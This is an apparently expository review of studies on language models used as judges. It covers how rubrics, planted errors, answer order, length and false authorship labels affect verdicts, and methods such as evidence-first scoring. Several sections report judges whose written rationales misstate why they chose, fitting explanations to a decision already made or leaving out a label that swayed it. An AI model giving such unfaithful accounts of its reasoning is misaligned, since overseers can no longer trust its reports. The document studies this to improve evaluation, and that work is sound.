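*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) found that verdicts depended heavily on the list of checks given to the judge, while changing the judge made little difference. When Claude judges gave only an overall verdict, they passed every correct report. But Sonnet also passed every report that had missed a finding, and Opus passed 75% of them. Neither had been asked to check for completeness. With six checks written by a person, the judges passed at least 95.8% of the correct reports and, in the main test, caught every flawed one. With a model-generated list, they passed at most 4.2% of the correct reports.

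A long list of checks can be too strict even if each item seems reasonable. If a good report has an 80% chance of passing each of 12 independent checks, only about 7% of good reports (0.8¹²) will pass them all. Adding more checks can't fix a list whose items don't match what the user wanted. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that extra computing power doesn't remove the systematic errors in lists that models write, and that a bad enough list can do more harm than having none.

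A person may not be able to write a complete list in advance either. *RubricCraft* (2026) describes earlier research in which people changed their criteria while grading, because they noticed some problems only after seeing actual answers. Someone who asks for a shorter email may not think to forbid changes to the refund until an assistant changes it. Reviewing the list once, before any answers exist, will therefore miss some requirements.

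Showing the judge less text can make a bad list of requirements more harmful. A judge that sees the user's full request might detect that "mentions the refund" is a poor summary of it, but a judge that sees only the list item and one paragraph of the answer can't. The experiment with *LIFT* couldn't reveal this risk, because a program generated the requirements first and then wrote the request from them, so the two always matched. When a model derives the list from a real request, it seems safer to cut the answer down to the relevant passage but keep the full request in the prompt.

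## Planted errors: which mistakes judges notice and whether the rationale names them

A judge can pick the better answer without noticing what is wrong with the other one. To find out whether it noticed, researchers need to know exactly what there was to notice, so some of them plant the error themselves:

1. They take a correct answer.
2. They make a second version with one deliberate error.
3. They ask the judge which version is better and why.
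4. They check whether it preferred the original and whether its rationale names the error.

A judge can easily guess the right verdict, but naming the error by luck is much harder.

Doddapaneni and colleagues used an early form of this design in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024). They edited answers in targeted ways that lowered their quality, then tested whether judges detected the drop. The judges they tested are now out of date, but newer studies use the same idea.

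### Four kinds of error

Li and colleagues built 2,092 pairs from public collections of questions on medicine, law, science, maths, logic and general knowledge. GPT-4o expanded short correct answers into explanations of three to five sentences, then wrote a flawed version of each containing one of four kinds of error, with 523 pairs for each kind.

Suppose the original answer says: "Amoxicillin usually clears this infection because it stops the bacteria from building cell walls, but people allergic to penicillin shouldn't take it." The four flawed versions might be:

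| Kind of error | What changes | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The answer gains a plausible but unsupported claim | "A 2019 trial showed that it also prevents reinfection for a year." |
| Logical reversal | One logical relation turns around | "It stops the bacteria from building cell walls because it clears the infection." |
| Overclaim | A cautious statement becomes absolute | "Amoxicillin always clears this infection." |
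| Omission | An essential condition disappears | The warning about penicillin allergy is missing. |

A separate call to GPT-4o rated how hard each error was to spot, from 1 to 5. If the rating was below 4, GPT-4o tried again, up to three times. About a fifth of the pairs never reached 4. One of the researchers confirmed by hand that these pairs contained the intended error, and they stayed in the set.

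The seven judges, all released in 2024 or 2025, were Llama-3.3-70B, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They had no rubric, only a short prompt with instructions to write a rationale of two to four sentences and then choose the more accurate, complete and reliable answer.

### Easy pairs and hard pairs

On the full set, most judges preferred the original more than 90% of the time for most kinds of error. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room for differences between judges (a ceiling effect).

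Li and colleagues therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro make some of the pairs harder by adding a minor flaw to the original and one or two true statements to the version with the planted error. This worked for 139 of about 288 pairs. They didn't use the judges' mistakes to select these pairs, so the test wasn't biased against any particular judge.

The table shows how often each judge preferred the original, in percent:

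| Judge | Full set, fabrications | Full set, omissions | Hard pairs, overall | Hard pairs, fabrications | Hard pairs, omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97 | 86 | 76.3 | 80.8 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92 | 92 | 72.3 | 71.8 | 38.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91 | 94 | 71.2 | 66.7 | 38.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94 | 93 | 70.1 | 76.9 | 33.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81 | 95 | 68.3 | 56.4 | 56.7 |
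| GPT-4o | 80 | 94 | 59.7 | 42.3 | 36.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67 | 95 | 51.1 | 26.9 | 51.7 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score on the hard pairs but preferred the original in only 36.7% of the omission pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. The two best judges on omissions, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini, were among the three weakest overall.

The hard set contains only 30 omission pairs, so these figures are too imprecise to show which judge is best at omissions. Sonnet's 95% interval runs from 23% to 52%, and Haiku's is the only one of the seven that excludes 50%. Still, none of the judges was reliable on these pairs.

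Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may also be reasonable choices. In a hardened omission pair, the original answer has a small fault, while the other answer adds true information but leaves out one condition. Omitting an allergy warning is clearly worse than the small fault, but omitting a rare legal exception may not be, so a careful person could prefer the answer that counts as wrong.

This excuse doesn't apply to the full set, because the originals there had no added faults. Sonnet was the weakest judge on omissions in that set, at 86% (523 pairs). GPT-4o-mini, which did far worse than Sonnet on fabrications, scored 95% on omissions.

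Length is a possible explanation, but probably not the whole one. An answer that keeps its conditions is usually a little longer than one that has lost them, so a judge that favors long answers will often choose it without noticing the omission. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama did have the most trouble when Li and colleagues padded the flawed answers to twice their length. But Gemini also added text to the flawed answers in the hard pairs, and GPT-4o-mini still did better than Sonnet on omissions there.

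### Right verdicts that don't name the error

Li and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, check the rationales. It received the question, both answers, the kind of error and the judge's rationale, and passed the rationale only if it pointed to the planted error. If the error was the missing allergy warning, "A warns people with a penicillin allergy" would pass. "A is more accurate" would fail because it doesn't name the error. "A explains better how the drug works" would also fail, even though the judge chose the right answer, because both answers explain this equally well.

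The evaluator graded the rationales for 100 correct verdicts from each judge on the full set, and 622 of the 700 passed. A person reread the 78 failures and thought 10 should have passed, which leaves 68 correct verdicts, about 10%, with an empty or wrong rationale. So when errors were fairly easy to spot, a judge that chose correctly usually gave a correct reason.

By a rough count, about 30 of the 78 failures concerned omissions and fewer than 10 concerned fabrications. Perhaps a judge can tell that one answer is more complete without identifying what the other lacks.

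A high share of good rationales can be misleading if the judge is seldom right in the first place. Li and colleagues therefore also calculated how often a judge was right and said why:

right and supported = share of verdicts that are right × share of right verdicts whose rationale passes

They applied this to a second hard subset, the 245 pairs on which at least one of the seven judges had erred. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 89.7% of these pairs, and 85.7% of its rationales passed, for a combined figure of 0.897 × 0.857 = 76.9%. GPT-4o-mini's rationales passed 75.0% of the time, but it was right on only about 27% of the pairs, so its combined figure was 0.27 × 0.75 = 20.3%.

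Almost all of this difference comes from the verdicts. The rationale figures are too uncertain to add much, with 95% intervals of 57–100% for Sonnet and 25–100% for GPT-4o-mini. The percentages and intervals match 6 passes out of 7 for Sonnet and 3 out of 4 for GPT-4o-mini, so the evaluator probably graded only a handful of rationales per judge here. Across those intervals, Sonnet's combined score could range from 51% to 90%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 7% to 27%.

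The choice of pairs also makes GPT-4o-mini look worse than it usually was. By definition, the subset includes every pair it got wrong, so it must have been right on the other 1,847. If the 27% refers to the order of answers that Li and colleagues used to select the pairs, GPT-4o-mini was right on about 91% of the full set in that order. Even this figure probably overstates its ability, because the correct answer always came first, and a judge that tends to choose the first answer would often have been right for that reason alone. The rationale test used the same order, so some of the failed rationales may come from such verdicts.

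The evaluator seems to have been slightly too strict. One person checked 120 of its decisions and agreed with 110 (kappa 0.83). In all ten disagreements, the evaluator had failed a rationale that the person would have passed. The person could see the evaluator's decisions while checking, which probably increased agreement. The evaluator showed no sign of favouring judges from its own family. It passed 50% of the 26 rationales by Claude models in this sample, while the person passed 73%.

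### Naming the flaw and finding the turn

A program can check a judge's explanation without another model if the judge has to give it in a fixed form. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, tested 21 models of late 2025 and early 2026 in this way. Each item is a pair of conversations about the same research paper, medical abstract or company report, and the judge can read the source. One conversation has a single flaw in one of the assistant's turns. The judge must say which conversation is better, which turn contains the flaw, and which of seven kinds it is:

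- contradicting an earlier statement
- evading the question
- burying the answer in a muddled reply
- making up an answer that the source doesn't contain
- forgetting an earlier instruction
- answering an ambiguous question without asking what the user meant
- refusing a question that the source answers

The judge gets credit only if all three parts are right. With three turns, a judge that guesses at random would get credit 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/7 = 1/42 of the time, or about 2%, compared with 50% if only the verdict counted.

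Tang and colleagues don't report the judges' accuracy on the verdict alone across the benchmark, so it is unclear how much the stricter rule lowers scores overall. They give full results for one pair, about the 2010 annual report of the seed company Monsanto. Of the 21 judges, 17 chose the better conversation, but four of those placed the error in the wrong turn, so only 13 got all three parts right.

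The same pair shows that a judge can get credit by luck even under a strict rule. All 21 judges correctly labelled the flaw as evasion, but weaker judges give many other flaws that label too. The weakest judges applied it to a share of flaws up to 42 percentage points above the true share. The lowest-ranked model, gpt-oss-20b, got full credit here, perhaps because the label it tends to use happened to be correct. GPT-5.5 named the right turn number and the right kind of flaw but chose the wrong conversation. If its three answers had been scored separately, two would have looked correct by coincidence.

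The rule can also be too harsh. In another pair, a user asks whether certain settings in a machine learning system are learned, and the assistant replies that it can't fully tell from the material, although the paper is clear that they aren't. gpt-oss-20b chose the right conversation and turn, and correctly described the planted flaw, which was that the assistant was unsure about something the paper makes clear. But it labelled the flaw evasion instead of an unnecessary refusal, so it got no credit. Most readers would accept its rationale, so a failure under this rule doesn't always mean that the verdict was unsupported. When Tang and colleagues stopped requiring judges to label the kind of flaw correctly, the ranking of the judges hardly changed.

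They rate judges and pairs on one scale, much as chess ratings work. A pair gets a high rating if many judges fail on it, and the chance that a judge succeeds is

1 / (1 + 10^((pair's rating − judge's rating) / 400))

Invented answers and unnecessary refusals were the easiest flaws, with a median rating of 849. Missing clarifying questions were the hardest, at 1525. Putting these medians into the formula gives a rough idea of how often each judge would get all three parts right:

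| Judge | Rating | Invented answer or needless refusal | Missing clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1959 | over 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1867 | over 99% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1706 | 99% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1510 | 98% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 867 | 53% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 762 | 38% | 1% |

The best judges could usually identify even the hard flaws, while the weakest almost never could. A missing clarifying question resembles an omission, because the judge must notice that something is missing from an answer that may contain nothing false. But some of the difficulty comes from bad labels. When Tang and colleagues checked 120 pairs by hand, 17 had a wrong or debatable label, and 11 of those were missing clarifying questions. They removed these 17 pairs and the hardest 5% of the rest, though other bad labels may remain.

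They also tried four new prompts on Claude Opus 4.7 because it had ranked below the smaller Sonnet 4.6. One made it compare the most plausible kinds of flaw before choosing, and another made it answer five diagnostic questions first. None of the four brought it up to the level of Sonnet 4.6 or the older Opus 4.6.

Tang and colleagues conclude that prompts can't make up for a lack of ability. But their explanation is partly about effort, since Opus 4.7 adjusts how long it thinks. It used an average of 549 tokens (words or parts of words) per pair, compared with 1,723 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers left every model's thinking at its default setting, so a higher setting might have helped where new prompts did not. However, using more tokens didn't guarantee a high rank, since several judges in the middle of the ranking used 7,000 to 10,000 per pair.

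### Right answers with wrong reasons

The planted error can also be in the reasoning of an answer whose conclusion is correct. For example, an assistant might say that 2 + 2 is 4 because adding two and two gives five. A judge that looks only at the conclusion will miss the error. Such errors matter when a user needs to apply the reasoning elsewhere or a developer wants to train a model on good explanations.

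*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested whether ten models could recognise wrong reasoning behind their own correct answers. Each model first answered a question correctly but gave a deliberately wrong explanation. It then received a new prompt containing the question and its answer, and had to judge whether the answer was correct but the reasoning wrong or misleading. On average, the models answered yes in 79% of cases. The rate was 100% for GPT-4o and 47% for GPT-5.

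The models did worse when the explanation was incomplete rather than wrong. They recognised only 46% of the incomplete explanations, when guessing would give 50%. This looks like the trouble that judges have with omissions, but it may also reflect how hard it is to say when an explanation is complete. In an example from the test's instructions, the question is which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime, and the supposedly incomplete reasoning is that 11 is the only one not divisible by 2 or 3. Mancoridis and Hitzig consider this insufficient because it doesn't rule out other divisors, such as 5. But it does rule out the other three options, so a judge could fairly call it complete.

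These figures measure whether a model agrees with itself, so they aren't accuracy scores. If a model tried to write a wrong explanation but produced a sound one, the right answer to the second question would be no, but the test would count that answer as a failure. The wording can also inflate scores, because the consistent answer was yes in all the tests of explanations, and a model that always said yes would have scored 100%. GPT-4o's perfect score may partly reflect a tendency to agree, which Mancoridis and Hitzig say future work needs to separate from real consistency.

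A medical comparison in the same paper gives another reason not to treat self-agreement as a sign of quality, because a model that consistently approves its own answers may be approving the same mistake twice. Models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more mistakes from a physician-checked set, even after the researchers allowed for differences in medical knowledge. The comparison doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes, since it involved only a few models and the link disappeared when the researchers compared medical topics within the same model.

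### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

Whoever plants an error must believe it is wrong, but an assistant that makes a mistake by accident usually doesn't recognize it. A judge that has learned the same falsehood won't recognize the mistake either, and planted errors rarely test for this.

Two earlier results fit this explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had particular trouble judging JudgeBench pairs built from its own genuine mistakes. Judges also caught far more of the deliberate violations in SEQUOR than of the accidental ones in IF-RewardBench.

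*RankJudge* contrasts directly with the JudgeBench result. GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations and came second as a judge. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a new set, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus rose from eleventh to third. Models seemed better at finding flaws they had planted themselves. However, GPT-4o wrote the errors for Li and colleagues and still ranked sixth of seven as a judge.

Li and colleagues also found that scores depended heavily on who wrote the errors. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new flawed answers for 200 of their questions, using the same instructions. Every judge did worse on every kind of error, by about 18 percentage points on average. On fabrications, Claude Sonnet 4.5's own score fell by 22 points and Llama-3.3-70B's fell by 40, yet GPT-4o had rated the two sets of errors as almost equally hard to spot. A result such as "this judge catches 97% of fabrications" therefore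 depends as much on who wrote the fabrications as on the judge.

The ranking of the judges was more stable. It was identical for fabrications and similar for reversals and overclaims, but not for omissions, where most scores were too close to rank reliably. Planted errors may thus be better for comparing judges than for estimating how many mistakes a judge will miss in use. But the ranking may not hold on other material. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led on these planted errors, but when Li and colleagues ran the same judges on JudgeBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. JudgeBench also has harder reasoning problems, so the difference isn't due only to how the errors arose.

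An error is also easier to find when two answers are nearly identical, because a judge can compare them line by line and see that one lacks the allergy warning. A judge can't do this when it grades a single answer. For this reason, Tang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write the two conversations separately and put both assistants in a similar situation, instead of just inserting a flaw into a copy of a good conversation. If one assistant made up an answer to a question that the source doesn't cover, the other also faced such a question but admitted it didn't know.

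The judges also scored the conversations in 100 pairs one at a time, from 1 to 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the good conversations more than four points higher on average than the flawed ones. For the three weakest judges, the gap was less than one point. A developer who plans to grade single answers should test the judge on single answers too.

Planted errors aren't always easier to notice than natural ones. Tang and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to make the flaws hard to notice and to keep everything else correct. A real assistant that misunderstands a document may make several related mistakes, and a judge has to notice only one of them to prefer the other answer.

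The mix of errors is artificial as well. Li and colleagues planted equal numbers of each kind, but a real assistant might rarely invent facts and often leave out conditions. On their full set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred the original in 97% of fabrication pairs, 99% of reversals, 99% of overclaims and 86% of omissions, while GPT-4o-mini did so in 67%, 88%, 94% and 95%. With equal numbers of each kind, Sonnet averages 95% and GPT-4o-mini 86%. If 80% of the errors were omissions and the other three kinds shared the rest equally, GPT-4o-mini would score higher, with an average of 93% to Sonnet's 88%. A team choosing a judge by its score on planted errors should first find out which errors its own assistant makes most often and weight the results accordingly.

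## Changing what should not matter: does the rationale explain the verdict?

A rationale can name a real error without being the reason for the verdict. A judge might choose an answer because it is longer, then justify the choice by citing a fault in the other one. To test for this, researchers run the judge again on the same answers after changing something unrelated to their quality, such as by reversing their order or adding a false label about who wrote them. If the verdict changes, it depended partly on that detail. If the verdict stays the same but the rationale changes to suit the detail, the judge probably wrote the rationale to fit a choice it had already made.

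These tests don't need an answer key, but they do need a comparison with identical reruns, because Yorke's repeated runs of GPT-4.1 showed that some verdicts change even when the prompt doesn't.

### Order, length and style

Zhou and colleagues tested 12 possible distractions in a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench. They began with pairs of answers for which people had chosen the better one. For most distractions, a model rewrote both answers, removing a feature such as a confident tone from the better answer and adding it to the worse one. A stronger model then discarded pairs in which the worse answer no longer seemed worse. To test order, the researchers moved the better answer from first place to second. The table shows how often a correct verdict became wrong, in percent:

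| Judge | Order | Length | Formatting | Confident tone | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52.8 | 66.0 | 41.1 | 35.3 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.8 | 41.2 | 22.4 | 17.7 | 22.2 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 25.4 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 9.0 | 12.4 |
| o4-mini | 9.1 | 30.5 | 13.7 | 10.3 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.9 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 11.6 | 11.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.6 | 11.2 | 22.1 | 5.9 | 10.2 |

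Some of these changes are noise, which should correct about as many verdicts as it makes wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 right verdicts to wrong and 291 wrong verdicts to right, a net loss of only 93 right verdicts in 4,504, or about two percentage points of accuracy. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the counts were 1,087 and 118, and accuracy fell by 22 points. Claude's net change combines the results for 12 distractions, so some could have larger effects that partly cancel out.

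### Verdicts that form a cycle

Verdicts can also contradict one another. Suppose a judge prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If "better" means higher overall quality, A would have to be better than itself, so at least one verdict is wrong, whatever the answers are.

All three rationales may still sound convincing. Imagine three explanations of why Venus is hot:

| | Accuracy | Brevity | Friendliness |
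|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | middle | worst |
| B | middle | worst | best |
| C | worst | best | middle |

Suppose answer A beats answer B on accuracy and brevity, B beats answer C on accuracy and friendliness, and C beats A on brevity and friendliness. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A could truthfully cite two advantages each time. But no fixed weighting of the three qualities produces all three verdicts, and nobody could discover this by reading one rationale.

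Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, looked for cycles in comparisons of summaries, where a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and Mistral-Small-3.1 judged eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the judges compared coherence, 0.8–4.1% of all groups of three summaries formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that random verdicts would produce. Yet 33–50% of the documents had at least one cycle, and the share reached 67% when Llama judged fluency.

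Gupta and Kumar warn that the low averages hide a widespread problem. So many documents are affected partly because eight summaries form 56 groups of three, which gives even a low rate many chances to produce a cycle. If cycles occurred at random at Llama's rate of 0.8%, about 36% of documents would have at least one, close to the 33% observed. Mistral's cycles were concentrated in fewer documents than chance would predict. At its rate of 4.1%, random cycles would have affected about 90% of documents, but only half had any, and in the worst document 30% of the groups formed cycles.

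Cycles also occur when judges compare chat answers. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used AlpacaEval, a collection of instructions for assistants. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were contradictory on 4.0% of instructions when the three assistants clearly differed in quality, and on 8.5% when they were close in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were contradictory on 21–23% in both cases, not far from the rate for random choices. Order bias caused some but not all of the contradictions.

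Wang and colleagues also counted contradictory ties, in which A ties with B and B with C, but A doesn't tie with C. A cycle or a contradictory tie appeared in 15% of all sets of five answers when Llama-3.1-70B was the judge, and in 24% when GPT-4o was. Most of these contradictions involved ties, which makes them weaker evidence of error. A tie may mean only that a difference is too small to matter, and two small differences can add up to one that matters.

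### False labels on equal summaries

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) examines judges' rationales as well as their verdicts. The judges compared summaries of documents, so the results may not carry over to chat answers. The dataset has 1,000 summaries, and each of the five small judges (7 to 9 billion parameters) made 1,000 comparisons per condition.

In early trials, the judges nearly always preferred a language model's summary to one from an older program that copies sentences out of the document. This preference was mostly justified, because the model's summaries were better. To remove the difference in quality, Tapwal and colleagues had the same language model write both summaries in most of their experiments. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. The judges saw the pairs under five conditions:

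- no labels
- "true" labels, which attribute summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to an older program
- swapped labels
- placebo labels, which look credible but carry no information
- a late reveal, in which the judge decides with swapped labels and then learns the "true" ones

When one model had written both summaries, even the "true" labels were wrong about summary 2.

The table shows how many times out of 1,000 each judge chose summary 1, and how many verdicts changed after the late reveal. The judges were given a plain prompt that asked for a verdict and a short explanation. The prompt allowed ties, but the judges never chose one.

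| Judge | No labels | "True" labels | Swapped labels | Placebo labels | Changed after late reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 | 78% |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 | 83% |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 | 82% |

The labels clearly affected the verdicts. Without them the choices were nearly even, and with "true" labels three judges chose summary 1 every time. It is less clear whether the judges responded to what the labels meant. If they preferred whichever summary carried the language-model label, swapping the labels should have moved their choices to summary 2, but all five still favoured summary 1. The paper's main text describes almost no movement towards summary 2 after the swap, but its appendix describes strong movement towards it.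 The safest conclusion is that adding labels changed many verdicts on summaries that people considered equal.

Tapwal and colleagues measure the effect on verdicts in two ways:

label-directed shift = share choosing the favoured summary with labels − share choosing it without labels

anchoring = label-directed shift / (movement towards the favoured summary + movement towards the other one + movement into ties)

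Negative movements count as zero. For Llama-3.1-8B with "true" labels, the shift is 0.86 − 0.47 = 0.39. There was no shift in any other direction, so the anchoring score is 1. This score can mislead when shifts are very small. In a later test, Qwen2.5-7B had an anchoring score of about 0.77 although its label-directed shift was only one percentage point.

Most verdicts changed after the late reveal, but this is hard to interpret because a judge may also change its verdict when a second request suggests that its first answer was wrong. Tapwal and colleagues do not describe a run in which they asked for a second verdict without revealing anything new.

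### When the verdict stays and the rationale moves

To study the rationales, Tapwal and colleagues used only comparisons in which the judge gave the same verdict with and without labels. Suppose a judge sees no labels, prefers summary 1 and explains that it covers the budget cuts. When a false label attributes summary 2 to an older program, the judge still prefers summary 1 but now explains that summary 2 reads like a list of copied sentences, although neither summary has changed. If the rationale described the features of the texts that the verdict was based on, the false label should not have changed the rationale.

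The rationale may have changed because the judge fitted it to the label after choosing, or because the label influenced the choice and the judge presented that influence as an observation about the text. Either way, the reader gets a wrong account of why summary 1 won. The evidence for this is strongest when the new claim is false, for instance if summary 2 contains no copied sentences.

A change in the rationale's wording alone is much weaker evidence. Summary 1 may have several real advantages, and a judge may mention a different one after any small change to the prompt. A change should count as evidence of after-the-fact justification only if it moves the rationale towards the label, and by more than a harmless edit does.

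To measure how much the rationales changed, Tapwal and colleagues used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. They define the distance between two rationales as (1 − cosine similarity)/2, which is 0 for identical rationales, 0.5 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. They report distances of about 0.75–0.81 for all five judges and conclude that the judges rewrote their rationales substantially. These distances are doubtful, because they would make two rationales for the same verdict less alike than two unrelated texts. The figures may instead be the share of rationales that changed by more than a set amount, a measure the paper also defines.

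The study also measured how often a rationale was closer to a description of the favoured label than to a description of the other label. The score was about 0.43 for Mistral, 0.25–0.35 for Llama, and at most about 0.10 for the other three judges. But the paper gives no such score for rationales written without labels, so it is unclear how much of the resemblance the labels caused. The study is therefore much better evidence that labels change verdicts than that they change rationales.

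### Labels that decide the verdict but go unmentioned

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) used a simpler measure, counting how often a rationale mentioned the label at all. Six judges compared 100 pairs of human answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short creative texts. In one test, the researchers added a sentence after the answers that dated one to 1950 and the other to 2025, then swapped the dates.

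When GPT-4o judged factual answers, swapping the dates changed the first answer's win rate by 30 percentage points. The dates must have decided at least 30 of the 100 comparisons, yet no rationale mentioned them. For Qwen3-235B, the shift was 32 points on factual answers, where 57% of its rationales mentioned the dates, and 29 points on creative texts, where only 5% did. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest shift on creative texts, 71 points, and never mentioned the dates.

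A judge could reasonably consider the date of a factual answer, since one from 1950 may be out of date, but its rationale should then mention the date. This justification is much weaker for creative writing. Labels for the author's gender had no clear effect, moving the results by at most about six points in no consistent direction.

In this experiment, and with the plain prompt in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, the judge had to write its verdict before its explanation, so the explanation could not have influenced the verdict. These results are a good reason to distrust explanations written after the verdict, but they don't show whether reasons written before it are more reliable.

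### Do the scores on each criterion account for the verdict?

Some prompts have the judge score several criteria and then give an overall verdict. The criterion scores serve as a rationale in numbers, and Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested whether they account for the verdict. Their judges compared answers to the Arena-Hard prompts with those of a baseline model. They rated correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, followed by an overall rating, all on a five-level scale. The researchers then looked for the weights that best predict the overall score:

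overall = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × safety + b₄ × conciseness + b₅ × style + error

They call the share of variation that the formula predicts **schematic adherence**. It equals

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average overall score)

Suppose a judge gives overall scores of 1, 3, 3 and 5, and the formula predicts 2, 2, 4 and 4. The squared errors add up to 4, and the squared differences between the judge's scores and their average add up to 8, so R² is 0.5 and the formula leaves half the variation in the overall scores unexplained. Feuer and colleagues also tried a more flexible formula with squares and products of the scores, and used whichever R² was higher.

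| Judge | Unexplained without reasoning | Unexplained with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 87.4–90.5% | 70.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 60.0–60.6% | 51.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% | none reported |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% | none reported |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges don't apply the rubric they receive. But their prompt has the judge decide how much each criterion matters for the task, which could explain part of the gap. Suppose answer A is more correct and answer B has better style. A judge could sensibly choose A if the user asked about tax and B if the user wanted a birthday poem. The criterion scores are the same in both cases, so a formula with fixed weights predicts the same overall score and must be wrong at least once, even though the judge followed its instructions.

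The software may also have widened the gap, because it recorded "no preference" when it couldn't find a score in the judge's output. This affected 13–17% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's criterion scores in the runs without reasoning, but only 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's. A verdict for A looks unexplained if the software has replaced the scores behind it with ties. This can't be the main cause of the gap for QwQ-32B, which lost at most about 5% of its scores in the runs that left 60% unexplained.

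High adherence wouldn't prove that the criterion scores led to the verdict, because a judge could form a general impression and then score every criterion to match it. In the results, correlations between most of the criteria were above 0.93. This may be a sign of such scoring, but it could also mean that good answers tend to be good in several ways at once.

### Reasoning first and separate scores

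Feuer and colleagues tested two models with and without reasoning before the verdict. Reasoning reduced the unexplained variation for both, though more than half remained. Zhou and colleagues also credit reasoning for the low error rates of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini on JudgeBiasBench. But Kimi-K2-Instruct, which they don't list among the reasoning models, did about as well.

Training a model to reason can make it less consistent as a judge. Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave contradictory judgments on 37% of sets of five answers, while a version of the same model trained to reason did so on 64%. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for grading with rubrics, treats reasoning as an option to test for each use because the evidence is mixed.

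Tapwal and colleagues tried a prompt that told the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. Without labels, the judges now called 71–84% of the pairs ties, much closer to the human verdicts. With "true" labels, ties fell to 8–22%, and the judges chose summary 1 in 66–92% of comparisons. Naming the criteria gave little protection against labels. Tapwal and colleagues describe this set-up as reasoning before the verdict, but the prompt they print puts the verdict before the explanation, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning first.

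Another remedy is to score each criterion in a separate call, as *Autorubric* does by default. This should reduce the halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the scores on the others. When Feuer and colleagues scored criteria separately, the scores changed a lot, but the ranking of the models stayed mostly the same.

A developer can also have a program compute the overall score from the criterion scores with fixed weights. Schematic adherence is then 100% by construction, and anyone can see how the scores led to the verdict. But the criterion scores may still be wrong, and fixed weights can't adapt to requests that call for different priorities, such as a birthday poem.

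### Recording evidence before scoring

The strictest remedy that Tapwal and colleagues tested is called Proof-Before-Preference:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary for each criterion and quotes the passages that support them. It gives no scores or verdict yet.
2. The notes become final. The judge scores each criterion from 0 to 5, using only the notes.
3. The scores determine the verdict, and a one-sentence justification must refer to the notes.

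With this method, labels hardly mattered. Gemma chose summary 1 in 34 of 1,000 comparisons without labels and in 39 with "true", swapped or placebo labels. No set of labels changed how often any of the five judges chose either summary by more than about one percentage point. After the late reveal, 5–22% of verdicts changed, compared with 76–85% under the plain prompt.

Changes of style also had little effect on verdicts under this method. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text, verdicts shifted towards it by 4–11 percentage points under the plain prompt and by 9–14 under the prompt with criteria. With evidence first, the shift was at most 2 points. A more confident tone gave nearly the same results.

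Much of this stability comes from ties, which made up 82–94% of the verdicts under every set of labels. A tie was usually the right answer for these pairs, but a judge that always answered "tie" would also be unaffected by the labels. Tapwal and colleagues don't state which prompt they used for the pairs that differed in quality, so it is unclear whether judges that record evidence first can still recognise the better summary. A developer could test this on pairs with planted errors.

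Tapwal and colleagues also do not describe any check that the quotes are genuine. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) includes one in its system, RULERS. RULERS turns a rubric into a fixed checklist, has the judge cite evidence for its decisions, and uses a program to check the citations against the text. It then uses 200 graded examples to fit the results to the human scale.

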